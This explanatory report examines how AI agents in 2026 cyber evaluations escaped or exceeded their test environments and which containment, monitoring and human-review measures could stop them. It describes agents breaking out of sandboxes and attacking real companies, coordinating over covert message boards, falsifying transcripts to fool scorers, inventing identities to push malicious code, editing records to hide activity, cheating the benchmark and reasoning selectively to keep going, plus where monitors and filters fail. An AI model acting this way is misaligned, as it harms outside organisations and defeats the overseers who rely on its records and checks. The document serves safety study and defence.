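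Supporters of hacking tasks can fairly reply that evaluators don't have to use one setting for every threat, and UK AISI lists research sabotage as a separate threat. Cyber tests also cover sabotage that requires a security breach, such as tampering with training data the agent has no permission to change. The reply fails if a company presents good results on a cyber range as evidence that its research is safe from sabotage.

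### Overstepping during ordinary work

Another objection is that an agent told to attack may behave differently from one that oversteps while doing a normal job. The attacker looks for weaknesses and may try to avoid the monitor, while the overeager agent may do its damage openly, with everyday commands that no attack detector would flag.

Anthropic's account of Mythos Preview, which Verma and Tkeshelashvili summarise, gives examples from earlier versions of the model. In one, the model was asked to stop a single evaluation job but shut down others as well. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* describes an OpenAI model that left its sandbox during internal use and posted results to a public code repository that the company had ruled off limits. Neither model had been told to attack anything.

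Qu and colleagues studied this behaviour directly, using 500 harmless tasks and about 7,500 runs. In one task, a user asks the agent to tidy a folder that contains rubbish, project files and the only copy of a set of passwords. Three of the four products they tested deleted the passwords. The agents had done what the user literally asked for, and they would have passed a test that scored only the tidying.

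Clearly stated limits make a large difference in such tasks. Claude Code never overstepped when the instructions spelled out what it was allowed to do, but it overstepped in 17.1% of runs on the same tasks when the researchers removed that passage. In ScopeBench, by contrast, models often broke plainly stated rules, probably because ScopeBench offers no permitted way to succeed, whereas an agent could finish the harmless tasks given to Claude Code without overstepping. Caldwell and colleagues therefore treat their violation rates as an upper limit for work where a permitted route exists. The two benchmarks also used different tasks and largely different models, so the comparison is only suggestive.

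Some safeguards that stop a determined attacker will not stop a careless agent. Blocking access to a database works whatever the agent's motive, but a monitor that checks for signs of hostile intent may miss an agent that deletes the wrong file while tidying up.

Testers can also measure safeguards on ordinary work, without telling an agent to attack. Qu and colleagues found that OpenHands, a product that stops to ask before continuing, overstepped in 0.2–4.5% of runs, depending on the model inside it. The three more permissive products did so in 5.4–27.7%. Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate ranged from 1.1% to 27.7% depending on the product, a wider spread than between models in any one product.

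## When AI agents went beyond the bounds of cyber tests in 2026

In July and August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and UK AISI each disclosed that agents in their cyber tests had attacked real people or organisations outside the exercise. All the tests were capability evaluations with the cyber classifiers switched off. The testers were not checking whether the sandbox, logs and staff would stop an agent that left the exercise.

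The incidents are still evidence about that question, though of a different kind from a control evaluation. Nobody asked these agents to attack outsiders, so the incidents are also evidence of what models do without being asked. But the testers had to reconstruct events afterwards from records kept for another purpose. The tests also had weaker safeguards than a released product has, so the failures don't show that a company's full protections would have failed.

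### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

OpenAI's agents were working on ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 tasks in which an agent has to retrieve a flag by exploiting one specified flaw in a piece of software. From 7 July, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents in separate sandboxes, which should have kept them off the internet and out of contact with one another. But the agents could install software from an internal package service, which was connected to the internet. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by researchers from METR and Redwood Research, reports that about 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model and about 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol.

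On 8 July, some agents found a way to leave messages for one another through the package service. About 1,200 agents eventually used this message board. Within hours of setting it up, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task without solving it. They could have submitted these flags for full marks, but they had read the paper describing the benchmark and expected the scorer to check how they had obtained the flags. They spent the next few days trying to get around this check, which OpenAI's version of the benchmark did not include.

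The attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, grew out of this effort. About 700 agents took part, hoping to find material that would show how the scorer worked. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that they ran code on dozens of the company's servers and obtained some private data and credentials for its messaging platform. Agents then turned to OpenAI's own network, and by 19 July they had administrator access to one of its research clusters. CNAS's *Washington Can’t Afford to Ignore AI’s Warning Shot* (2026), a commentary from an American think tank, describes the incident as the first publicly known case of AI models escaping an isolated test environment.

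OpenAI had missed earlier warnings. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission. The leaders who dealt with an outage of the package service in early July did not know the extent of this activity. Their staff closed the security holes they had found and rebuilt the service, which happened to erase the old messages. OpenAI then let the tests resume, and the agents had a new board about a day later.

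Hugging Face locked the agents out on 13 July and disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI's security monitoring raised an alert only on 19 July, and its investigators linked it to the intrusion the next day. OpenAI made its part public on 21 July. It locked away the research model's weights, delayed its largest training runs and tightened its security. It also hired outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to validate its key findings, according to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*.

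### Anthropic's four incidents

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its own records. On 23 July it began searching about 141,000 test runs for signs that a model had reached the internet. It stopped all its cyber evaluations that day and had identified three incidents by the next. A week later it published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). A fourth incident turned up in August in a set of transcripts that the first search had missed. Anthropic then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

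All four incidents happened in capture-the-flag tasks built by Irregular. In its prompts, Anthropic told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but the machines were online because of a misunderstanding between the two companies. The prompts did not limit where a model could look for the flag. There were seven runs, each with about 10 to 34 hours of active work.

Four of the runs involved Claude Opus 4.7 and the same victim. Irregular had given its fictional target a name that matched a real company's web address. When the model had trouble reaching the fictional company, it attacked the real one, got into a database with several hundred rows of live data, and deleted some records. In each run, the model eventually recognised in its reasoning that the company was real, but did not stop.

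Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository from which most Python software is installed. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from that system to enter the company's database. In another incident, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's web application, then stopped once it concluded that the system was real. The earliest incident, which Anthropic found last, occurred in January, when an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into third-party systems after failing to abort its task.

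The affected organisations did not notice the intrusions any sooner than Anthropic did. By the end of July, Anthropic had made contact with two of the three organisations affected by the first three incidents, and neither had detected the intrusion. The January attack went unnoticed for about seven months. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) announced changes to its monitoring and test environments at the end of August.

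### UK AISI's test with open internet access

UK AISI compared a new cyber range with an existing one over 122 runs with seven models. It deliberately gave the agents internet access so that they could download tools as a human attacker would. It did not tell them to leave outsiders alone, because it had not been clear that models with alignment training needed that instruction.

Between 25 and 28 July, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and invented several people to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused the code. The agent also tried to get real people, or their AI coding tools, to run files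 it sent them. UK AISI has identified no resulting real-world harm, but it acknowledges that in several cases only human vigilance prevented it.

UK AISI's security staff discovered the activity on 28 July, three days after it began, when general network monitoring alerted them to unusual data leaving a test machine. Within an hour they had ended every run and isolated the machines. The runs themselves were not being monitored for actions outside the test's scope.

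UK AISI published its account on 4 August. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) quotes Anthropic's first response, which called for "a broader conversation" about how to test capable agents safely. At that stage, Anthropic publicly emphasized testing practice rather than its model.

Meta and Google have confirmed that their models also entered real companies' systems during tests. CNN covered Meta's case in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026), and The Indian Express covered Google's in *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google’s AI* (2026).

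### Boundary, task and conduct

In their accounts, the testers mix together three causes: the boundary around the test, the task, and the model's own conduct. Separating them helps because each needs a different remedy.

The boundary differed in each case. OpenAI had tested its sandbox, but its agents got out through previously unknown flaws in the package service. Anthropic wrongly thought its partner's environment was sealed, and UK AISI left its own environment open. Only OpenAI's case therefore shows agents defeating a barrier. It also shows that one shared service can badly weaken a design that otherwise keeps thousands of agents apart.

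Many agents seem to have gone out of bounds because their tasks were impossible. Of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model before the incident. These made up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. The benchmark's developers estimate that 30–40% of the target programs cannot be exploited through the specified flaw. OpenAI found that its agents rarely gave up, even on tasks that looked impossible, and that the agents with the most computing time did most of the damage. In UK AISI's test, a faulty prompt in some runs led the agent to believe that it could succeed only by going beyond the rules.

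A bad task cannot be the whole explanation for this behaviour, however. UK AISI also saw it in some runs where the agent had the instructions it needed to solve the task as intended, and many of OpenAI's agents kept going for days after they had the correct flag. Even when a task is impossible, that alone does not explain why an agent would go beyond the bounds of the test.

UK AISI's test offers the closest thing to a comparison of the models' conduct, since the internet was equally open in all 122 runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs (21%). GPT-5.6 Sol did so in one of 35 runs (3%), and the other five models did so in none of their 44. The models themselves probably account for some of the difference, but the comparison is rough. The faulty prompts may have been unevenly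 distributed across the models, and a less capable model may get stuck before it considers attacking an outsider. The runs were also not independent, because some agents found and used accounts that an earlier agent had left behind.

OpenAI traces part of its agents' conduct to training. In a training run that contributed to the research model, it found rising rates of complex cheating and of unauthorised communication between agents. The training went on to reward some of the cheating. OpenAI also found that agents adopted one another's goals too readily. One agent hesitated over whether it should be attacking a real company, then went ahead when another agent posted an approval with a six-minute deadline.

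METR found that, of 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90% quickly joined in, although they acknowledged in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task. Some agents refused, and a few took destructive steps to stop others from copying private data. Nearly all of these agents ran on the same model, so knowing an agent's model is not enough to predict what it will do.

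### How Anthropic changed its assessment

In July, Anthropic judged its incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". A harness is the software that connects a model to its tools and test environment. Anthropic had told the models they were offline, and cyber ranges often contain realistic details, so a model might reasonably mistake a real company for a simulated one. Anthropic was also encouraged that the newest of the three models had stopped when it realised its target was real.

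On 9 September, Anthropic withdrew much of this assessment and described two forms of misalignment. One was biased reasoning, in which a model reads the evidence selectively to justify carrying on. The other was recklessness, a willingness to keep pursuing a task even when this could cause harm. Anthropic also admitted that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed when its only evidence was what Claude had written.

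The evidence for biased reasoning comes mainly from Mythos 5. Early in its run, the model reasoned that publishing the package would be unacceptable on the real internet. It then concluded that it was in a simulation, partly because the systems showed the year as 2026, and it never revisited that conclusion. Anthropic later showed the same outputs to other copies of the model, one at a time and without the rest of the run. These copies were much more likely to recognise a real system. The model had also noted several times during the incident that its next step would work whether the internet was real or simulated.

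This behavior is hard to explain as an honest mistake. A model that attacks only because it thinks the target is fake should become more hesitant as evidence grows that the target is real, but in Anthropic's replays Mythos 5 stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic also examined the model's internal activity, but found only weak support for its interpretation.

The other two models that Anthropic studied in depth behaved differently. Opus 4.7 identified its target as a real company but assumed that it was allowed to attack, because the company was reachable and had the right name. It failed mostly by not checking. The internal research model spent a long time testing whether the internet was real and drew the wrong conclusion before correcting itself. Its decision to stop may have been luck, since it usually carried on when Anthropic replayed the run. The replays remove much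 of the support for the hope expressed in July that newer models were already behaving better.

Anthropic still believes part of its original explanation, that none of the incidents would have happened if the environments had been sealed. It found no single cause in training. It considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is telling Claude to carry out a cyberattack. But its pre-release checks had not detected misalignment this severe, so its confidence about ordinary use deserves some caution.

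UK AISI's researchers reached a similar view of Mythos 5 from their own incident. In *Alignment investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found that the model often gave invalid reasons for treating the open-source maintainer as simulated. For example, it inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a file for an AI coding assistant, though many human programmers use such assistants. Every clearly invalid reason they identified supported the conclusion that the maintainer was not real, whereas careless errors would presumably have sometimes supported the opposite conclusion. This finding depends on the researchers' own judgement of which reasons were invalid. They also found that, in simulations, the model often attacked in situations where it said, if asked, that attacking would harm real people.

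### The argument that containment is the main lesson

Others put more weight on the test environment. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* stresses that the cause of Anthropic's incidents "was not a model deciding to break out". Anthropic had instructed its models to attack, removed their filters and told them that nothing they could reach was real, but an open connection let them reach real companies. It is unclear how much a model's behavior under those conditions shows about its character.

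Containment also has practical advantages. Cutting off internet access would have prevented the attacks in Anthropic's and UK AISI's tests, whatever the models were inclined to do. Engineers can check whether a machine is online, whereas Anthropic took weeks to form a tentative view of what its model had believed. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) says that test environments must prevent harm whether or not models behave as expected, and treats alignment as an additional concern. Control evaluations are based on the same idea.

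OpenAI's case complicates this argument because OpenAI did try to contain its agents. A defender of containment can reply that the barrier was poor, since thousands of sandboxes shared a service connected to the internet, and that OpenAI had weeks of warning. But OpenAI did not know about the flaws its agents used, and more capable agents will presumably find more such flaws.

Sealing off the test lab also does nothing about an agent that works on live systems, such as a company's servers, and tends to explain away signs that it has gone too far. Such reasoning may even mislead a monitor that reads it, as Anthropic found when it tried one of its offline monitors on the Mythos 5 transcript.

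Containment is the right main lesson for anyone running cyber tests, because it would have been enough in most of these cases and does not require knowing what a model believed. That lesson is much less useful to a company deciding how much access to give the same models in daily work.

### Concealment and coordination

The incidents differ most in whether agents hid what they were doing and whether they worked together.

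| Case | Concealment or deception | Coordination between agents | Escape from the sandbox |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Some agents falsified records of their own actions; attempts to deceive people were rare | Extensive, through the message board | Yes |
| Anthropic | None found | None found; each agent worked alone | None; the connection was already open |
| UK AISI | Fake identities; earlier activity edited to look harmless | Some, through public messages | None found |

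In OpenAI's case, METR found that at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts (7%) had been falsified at some points to show a different action from the one the agent had taken. All the examples were small and obvious trials of the technique. The agents' written reasoning about the technique concerned the automated scorer, which they expected to read their transcripts. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises the same review and concludes that agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. A typical example of the worst behaviour the reviewers found was a malicious code change with a misleading description.

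The agents' motive gives limited reassurance to people who rely on transcripts, because a record altered to fool a scorer would also mislead a person or monitor reading it later. METR saw no sign that agents managed to rewrite their transcripts, but it could not rule out falsification too subtle for its searches to catch.

Anthropic found no attempt to hide evidence or evade oversight, and no sign that its models had goals beyond the assigned task. This is weaker evidence about Mythos 5 than it may seem, because the same model did try to cover its tracks in UK AISI's test. The difference may be that a person challenged the model in that test, while nobody confronted it in Anthropic's incident, so it had less reason to conceal anything. UK AISI's account describes deception aimed at outsiders and does not mention any attempt to mislead the testers.

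Agents coordinated in a much simpler way in UK AISI's test than in OpenAI's. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate with others on the same challenge, with instructions for reusing what it had left behind, and later agents found and followed them. UK AISI had not planned for its agents to meet on a public website. OpenAI believes its own agents' unauthorised communication started as a side effect of training models to work in teams, a skill developers want. If so, other developers who train models for teamwork should expect similar behaviour.

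### METR's independent reviews

Most of this evidence comes from the organisations whose tests went wrong. METR's review of the OpenAI case is the main exception. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days. They took no payment, though OpenAI gave them free model access, which they valued at roughly $400,000.

OpenAI chose the period the review would cover, which Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives as 7 to 13 July. The formal start date was 26 June, but nearly all the transcripts date from 7 July or later. The review therefore left out the message boards that agents had been using in training since May, as well as the later attack on OpenAI's own network. It also did not cover how well the safeguards had worked, how training had produced the behaviour, or whether OpenAI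 had investigated properly. As a result, the fullest outside account of any of these incidents describes the agents' actions in detail but includes very little about the oversight that failed to stop them.

OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report. METR says that, except where noted, the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions. The researchers acknowledge that some of their decisions about wording and redaction were affected by not wanting to discourage companies from inviting reviewers in future, but they stand by their findings.

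The volume of material was another difficulty. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the researchers left most of the reading to agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. These agents made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time, and they tended to adopt the point of view of the agents whose transcripts they were reading. METR did not catch any of them lying, but was not confident it would have noticed. It also could not question the research model behind most of the attack, because OpenAI had closed off access to it.

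METR has also agreed to investigate Anthropic's four incidents. Anthropic announced that the investigation would initially last eight weeks, that METR would have access to transcripts from outside the dates of the incidents, and that Anthropic staff would be allowed to share confidential information. METR had a narrower remit at OpenAI. In October, UK AISI was sharing its transcripts with METR for a third review. Neither the Anthropic review nor the UK AISI review appears to have produced a public report by early December 2026.

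Until they do, the finding that Mythos 5 was misaligned depends on Anthropic's study of its own model and UK AISI's study of its own test. The two groups discussed their results, so their agreement is not fully independent, but their interests differed. UK AISI had some reason to blame the model rather than its own set-up, while Anthropic would have looked better if the test environments had been entirely at fault. That makes Anthropic's retreat from its July position somewhat more persuasive.

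## Containment, monitoring and human review around a cyber test

At the end of August 2026, a month after disclosing its first three incidents, Anthropic admitted that it had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. When that configuration was wrong, little else could stop the models. The company has since added other layers to its own tests and asked its testing partners to do the same.

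UK AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations after the July incident. On 1 October, its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) announced that the institute could resume most of its testing. It had tightened its control of internet access, begun monitoring evaluations as they run, and reassessed how it designs tasks and their environments. The National Cyber Security Centre supported the work. On 12 November, the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), Australia's signals intelligence and cyber security agency, published *Securing AI testing environments* (2026). ASD wrote it for organisations that test agents with access to tools, credentials or networks, or with some of the usual safeguards turned off.

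ASD advises these organisations to begin with threat modelling, working out how an agent could misuse its tools, permissions or network access. The answer determines which layers a test needs. An agent with a working password and a route to the internet needs much closer supervision than one solving a puzzle on a single sealed machine, where it can do little damage.

### Limits on permissions and networks

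An access rule blocks forbidden requests before they go through, based only on which account or machine is making the request and what it is requesting, whatever the agent is trying to achieve. A sandbox applies the same idea to a whole computing environment. UK AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* explains that when a model uses a tool, for example to run code, the institute carries out the action inside a sandbox to limit the model's access to other systems.

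Anthropic now asks every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to work without internet access by default. The sandbox may connect only to the service that runs the model, and the keys to that service must stay outside the sandbox. The tester must verify this before each evaluation. This check would probably have prevented the July incidents, in which Anthropic and its partner had different ideas about whether the machines were online. Anthropic also wants partners to let the model look for weaknesses in the sandbox before an evaluation, offline and under close supervision, with instructions to stop and report anything it finds.

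ASD also advises testers to limit an agent's permissions and make its credentials short-lived and easy to revoke. If a password expires after an hour, it is of little use to an agent that finds it in an old log the next day.

These limits cannot prevent an agent from misusing access that it needs for its task, and they work only if engineers set them up correctly. When Anthropic searched transcripts of its recent internal evaluations, it found no case of a model breaking out of the company's sandbox software. It did find various configuration mistakes that models had exploited, though none had led to the compromise of an outside system. At Anthropic, at least, set-up mistakes seem to be more common than escapes.

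OpenAI's agents escaped, and the company has since changed its networks. The trade publication SecurityWeek reports that if an agent takes over one part of OpenAI's research infrastructure, it should no longer be able to reach the internet or the internal network without getting past another barrier. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons for strengthening the company's safeguards: the Hugging Face incident and early evidence that its Astra model might reach the Critical level of cyber capability.

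Isolation makes a test somewhat less realistic. UK AISI had opened its July test to the internet so that agents could fetch the tools a human attacker would use. In a sealed test, the evaluator has to supply those tools in advance or leave them out. If a test of an unreleased Claude model needs the internet, Anthropic intends to work out with the evaluator whether they can reliably detect and halt a run that leaves its scope. Monitoring then has to provide some of the containment that a closed network would have provided.

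The engineering also takes a lot of staff time. In April, months before it discovered the incidents, Anthropic had moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and its product teams had stopped developing most new features. Among other changes, the company set its computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default and reduced the number of accounts with standing access to model weights or customer data. The cluster rules did not apply to partners' machines, and by Anthropic's own account the effort missed evaluations, especially those run by other companies.

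### Prompts and the model's own safeguards

ASD cautions against relying solely on limits written into the prompt or on the model's training to make it behave, though both take much less work than enforcing limits from outside the model. In Anthropic's replays of the Mythos 5 incident, written reminders did not always stop the model, and they worked less well as it continued. The researchers inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope, at points shortly before the model did something harmful. The model stopped in 90% of replays when the reminder was the last thing it had read, in 55% after one further turn of reasoning and action, and in 40% after three turns, but it never stopped without a reminder.

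The run contained nearly 1,900 actions, so a rule whose effect halves within a few turns offers little protection by itself. But these replays start when the model is already on the wrong course. A clear rule at the beginning might have prevented that, which the experiment did not test.

Opus 4.7 responded better to instructions. Anthropic replayed the model's attack on the real company from several points, and the model continued to engage with the company's website in about 69% of replays. When the researchers added a notice to the site's output forbidding access, the figure fell to about 23%, and most of the remaining engagement was read-only. A firmer note in the user's message ended all contact. Instructions therefore help, but how well they work depends on the model, the wording and when the model reads them, whereas a firewall rule applies to every action.

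Prompts can also be wrong. Anthropic told models in its prompts that they had no internet access when they did. The company now wants partners to write such limits as instructions, like "You should not access the internet", rather than as descriptions of the environment. An instruction still gives the model guidance if a firewall fails and the description becomes false.

Agents are also vulnerable to prompt injection. They read text from many sources besides their operator, and an outsider may have planted instructions in it. iTnews' *ASD says prompt injection in AI cannot be fixed* reports that the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) urges organisations to put controls in the harness around the model.

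ASD wrote its guidance partly for tests that require evaluators to reduce the model's own safeguards or switch them off, and nobody can depend on safeguards that are off. The model still has its general training in good conduct, but outsiders have few ways to tell how strong its effect is.

Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5. One version's training included exercises in which the task was impossible and the model earned a reward only for accepting failure without trying to get around the obstacle. The version trained without them did slightly worse on alignment evaluations, but the difference was within the usual variation between training runs. Employees found this version much more usable, and Anthropic released it. The company has since called removing the exercises a mistake that probably contributed to the model's unusual misalignment. UK AISI's testers, who gave the released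 model an open internet connection, had no way to take such a decision into account.

### Cyber classifiers

A cyber classifier monitors a model's inputs and outputs in real time. It can end a session before the first harmful command runs, whether a criminal requested the attack or the model generated it unprompted.

After the incidents, Anthropic checked whether its existing safeguards would have stopped the three it had investigated in depth, which did not include the January incident. The classifiers for Claude Fable 5, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 all reacted within the first 7,000 tokens of each transcript. This was unsurprising because the opening instructions described an offensive security exercise, so the researchers also scored the models' actions without the instructions. Each classifier flagged more than 40% of the turns in each transcript, and a single flag is enough to end a session.

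This result is reassuring for ordinary customer use, because someone attempting such an attack with a released model would have to get through hundreds of turns without one flag. But many of the flagged turns came before the models had reached the internet, when they were still attacking the practice targets as instructed. In a cyber test, the classifiers would therefore have prevented the incidents by stopping the test itself.

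Anthropic leaves these filters out of its cyber tests because they raise too many alarms. A filter usable in such a test would need information about the test's scope.

### Live monitors

A live monitor reviews an agent's actions during the run and can block an action, pause the agent or alert a person. According to *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), the monitor is commonly a language model, used alongside ordinary security and network monitoring. The monitoring model may read the agent's actions, written reasoning, or both.

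Anthropic asks its partners to give the monitor a statement of the test's scope and have it watch the agent's reasoning, actions and network activity. If the agent goes out of scope, the monitor should alert a person and end the exercise. UK AISI's move to real-time monitoring addresses a similar gap, because nobody had been watching its July runs for actions outside the test.

For its internal tests, Anthropic built a narrower live monitor that looks for a model aggressively probing its environment, trying to escape from it, or unexpectedly gaining internet access. If it detects any of these, the monitor blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. A model in a sealed test rarely has a good reason to do any of these things, so the monitor doesn't have to distinguish legitimate attacks from illegitimate ones. That presumably keeps false alarms low enough for it to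 run during cyber tests, which the classifiers cannot do.

Anthropic reports that its new blocking monitors reliably catch the behaviour seen in the three incidents. Engineers built the monitors after the incidents and with such behaviour in mind, so this is weaker evidence than it sounds, and it does not show how the monitors would handle a failure that nobody has yet seen.

The results for an older filter are more informative. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, has an "auto mode" in which a general action filter checks each proposed action unless a rule already permits it. The filter's purpose is to stop an agent from doing something dangerous that its user did not intend, in any kind of work. When it denies an action, it gives the agent a reason, and the agent can try something else. Anthropic calculated what the filter would have done in each incident and replayed some of the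 runs to see how the models reacted:

| Model in the incident | Actions the filter would have denied | What the model did after a denial, in a limited number of replays |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 66% | Often tried something similar, which the filter denied again |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55% | Generally stopped attacking the real company |
| Internal research model | 7% | Rarely continued the attack |

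Anthropic concludes that the filter would have stopped the first two incidents but might not have prevented harm in the third. This does not follow from the percentages of denied actions alone, because they do not measure the chance of stopping an incident. Denying half of an agent's actions is enough if the agent gives up at the first denial, but denying two-thirds may not be if the filter lets the most damaging step through. Anthropic believes the filter would have been broadly successful against Mythos 5, which kept trying, but has not tested enough to estimate how often the model would eventually have got past it.

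The internal research model, by contrast, seldom persisted after a denial, but it would have received very few. Anthropic suspects that the model's run looked too much like an ordinary capture-the-flag exercise, which the filter's instructions allowed. A general filter adapted to security work needs an exception for authorised exercises so that it doesn't obstruct the job, but that exception may let through a real attack that resembles an exercise.

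Even with that exception, the filter raises too many alarms for Anthropic to use it in cyber tests. Auto mode also needs a user present, because after three denials in a row it prompts the user to decide whether to go ahead. This works for a programmer at a keyboard but not for a batch of tests running overnight. Any monitor that checks actions before they run also delays the agent and requires extra compute for a second model.

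### Offline monitors

An offline monitor checks the transcript after the agent has acted, often after the run is over. This is too late to prevent the harm it finds, but the tester can still respond by warning the victims, repairing the environment and cancelling the next batch of runs. The monitor can also review a whole run at once, so it may detect a pattern in actions that looked harmless individually. False alarms at this stage don't interrupt any work, but someone still has to read them.

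Before July, Anthropic monitored some high-risk evaluations live but generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts. Sampling is a reasonable way to estimate how often a common fault occurs, but it can easily miss something that happened in seven runs out of many thousands. The January intrusion went unnoticed until August. Anthropic has since extended offline monitoring to most of its internal use of agents.

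A search that covers every transcript in a large set needs a first step that takes little compute. After the discovery of the fourth incident, Anthropic searched 481 million transcripts, first scanning for simple signs of internet access, such as public web addresses. This left 9.2 million transcripts, about 2% of the total, for Claude to review. Claude reviewed only the transcripts flagged by the scan, so the search would miss any incident that showed none of these signs.

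OpenAI's internal monitoring also works in stages. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists probes of a model's internal activity, an AI reviewer, an AI agent that investigates, a further automated investigation and finally a human response. According to SecurityWeek, the probes inspect this activity at every token the model produces. A design like this reserves the more intensive checks for the small share of activity that looks suspicious.

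Anthropic also tested one of its offline monitors on the three incidents. The monitor would probably have caught two of them, including the one in which the action filter denied the fewest actions, and missed the third.

UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2 December 2026) notes that many monitoring techniques are new and that their effectiveness and limits are poorly understood. Taylor and colleagues have used UK AISI's tests of unreleased models to track the model properties that monitoring depends on. They report that many of these properties are weakening, some faster than they had anticipated. The same monitor may therefore perform well on this year's models but worse on next year's.

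Monitoring during training also carries a risk, because a model that loses reward whenever a monitor flags it may learn to avoid detection instead of avoiding the behaviour. Anthropic modified the live classifier for its training environments to reduce this incentive. Some of its higher-risk environments were still paused at the end of August, pending a manual review or an updated classifier.

### Human review and a tested shutdown

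People mostly see what the monitors pass on, so they tend to act last, minutes to months after the event. They can do things a monitor cannot, such as telephone an affected company, decide whether an ambiguous action was legitimate, or call off a whole programme of tests. ASD recommends ensuring that operators can isolate systems or stop testing when needed, and testing the emergency shutdown procedure.

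Two of Anthropic's incidents show why a shutdown needs testing. In one, the January run, the early version of Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable and recognised that it could no longer solve the task. It tried the command for ending the run, but a fault in Anthropic's harness made the command fail. The model tried to give up seven more times. Between attempts, it explored its surroundings and broke into a third party's machine. It stopped only when its token budget ran out.

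In the internal research model's run, the environment automatically switched off the target machine after 24 hours but left the agent running. The agent searched for the missing target and reached the public internet. Anthropic later replayed this run with one added instruction, which let the model end the task without penalty if it gave a valid reason for thinking the environment had failed. The model ended the task every time, within four turns of discovering that the target was gone. When the replay began later, with the model already reasoning about whether the internet was real, it ended the task within ten turns only 40% of the time. A working way to quit takes almost no effort to provide, and it seems to help most when the agent learns of it early.

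ASD's advice concerns the operators because it would be unwise to depend on an agent's willingness to quit. Operators also have to shut down more than the agent's process. In UK AISI's July test, later agents used accounts that an earlier agent had left behind and that had stayed open after its run ended. Credentials that can be revoked quickly help only with accounts that the operators issued.

UK AISI's staff ended every run within an hour of discovering the July activity, so the shutdown worked once they knew about the problem. But UK AISI acknowledges that an outsider, the maintainer of the project under attack, refused the malicious code, and testers cannot count an outsider's alertness among their own safeguards.

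Reviewers also make mistakes, especially when flags arrive faster than they can read them. By spring 2026, Anthropic was producing training environments faster than it could vet them. Its automated monitors flagged some that rewarded cheating or had other faults, and human reviewers then reviewed each flag. They wrongly dismissed some as false alarms, so those faulty environments stayed in training longer than they should have. In April the company stopped all changes to its training environments for about a month. During that time it flagged more than 10% of them and reinstated those only after repairs. It is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag.

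These reviewers were checking training environments, not live attacks, but responding to alarms from a cyber test is similar work. Most flags will be harmless, and investigating each one properly delays other work. Stricter rules for dismissing flags lengthen those delays.

Stopping also disrupts an organisation's work. UK AISI was without its highest-risk cyber evaluations for about two months. OpenAI paused one kind of training for two weeks on models it meant to release, according to SecurityWeek, and was still holding back its largest planned training run in August. An organisation under pressure to release a model has a reason to put off stopping, so it makes sense to decide beforehand who can order a stop and on what evidence.

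### Why layers are combined and how they fail together

Anthropic's check gives some direct support for combining layers. Each of the three incidents would have set off either the action filter or the offline monitor, even without the cyber classifiers and the monitors built afterwards. The action filter works during a run and the offline monitor only after it, so together they would have detected all three incidents but not necessarily prevented them. The check also covered only three transcripts, which Anthropic chose because the attacks had succeeded.

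The usual argument for layers is that an attack has to get past all of them. If two monitors each miss one attack in ten, and their misses are unrelated, both will miss only one in a hundred. If they miss the same attacks, the second monitor adds nothing. The failures of real layers will usually be partly related, and the incidents give several reasons to expect this.

A single decision or mistake can disable several layers. In Anthropic's tests, the misunderstanding with its partner left the network open and also made the prompt untrue. The decision to measure full capability had already removed the classifiers. Anthropic probably saw less reason to watch for outgoing connections because it believed the machines were offline. Multiplying the failure rates of network limits, prompts, classifiers and monitoring beforehand would therefore have greatly underestimated the risk.

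Monitors may also depend on the same evidence. If two models read the same transcript and it is incomplete or false, both will go wrong. A crude check of a separate source can be more useful than another sophisticated reading of the transcript. For example, the network monitoring that alerted UK AISI to its incident did not depend on the agent's account of what it was doing.

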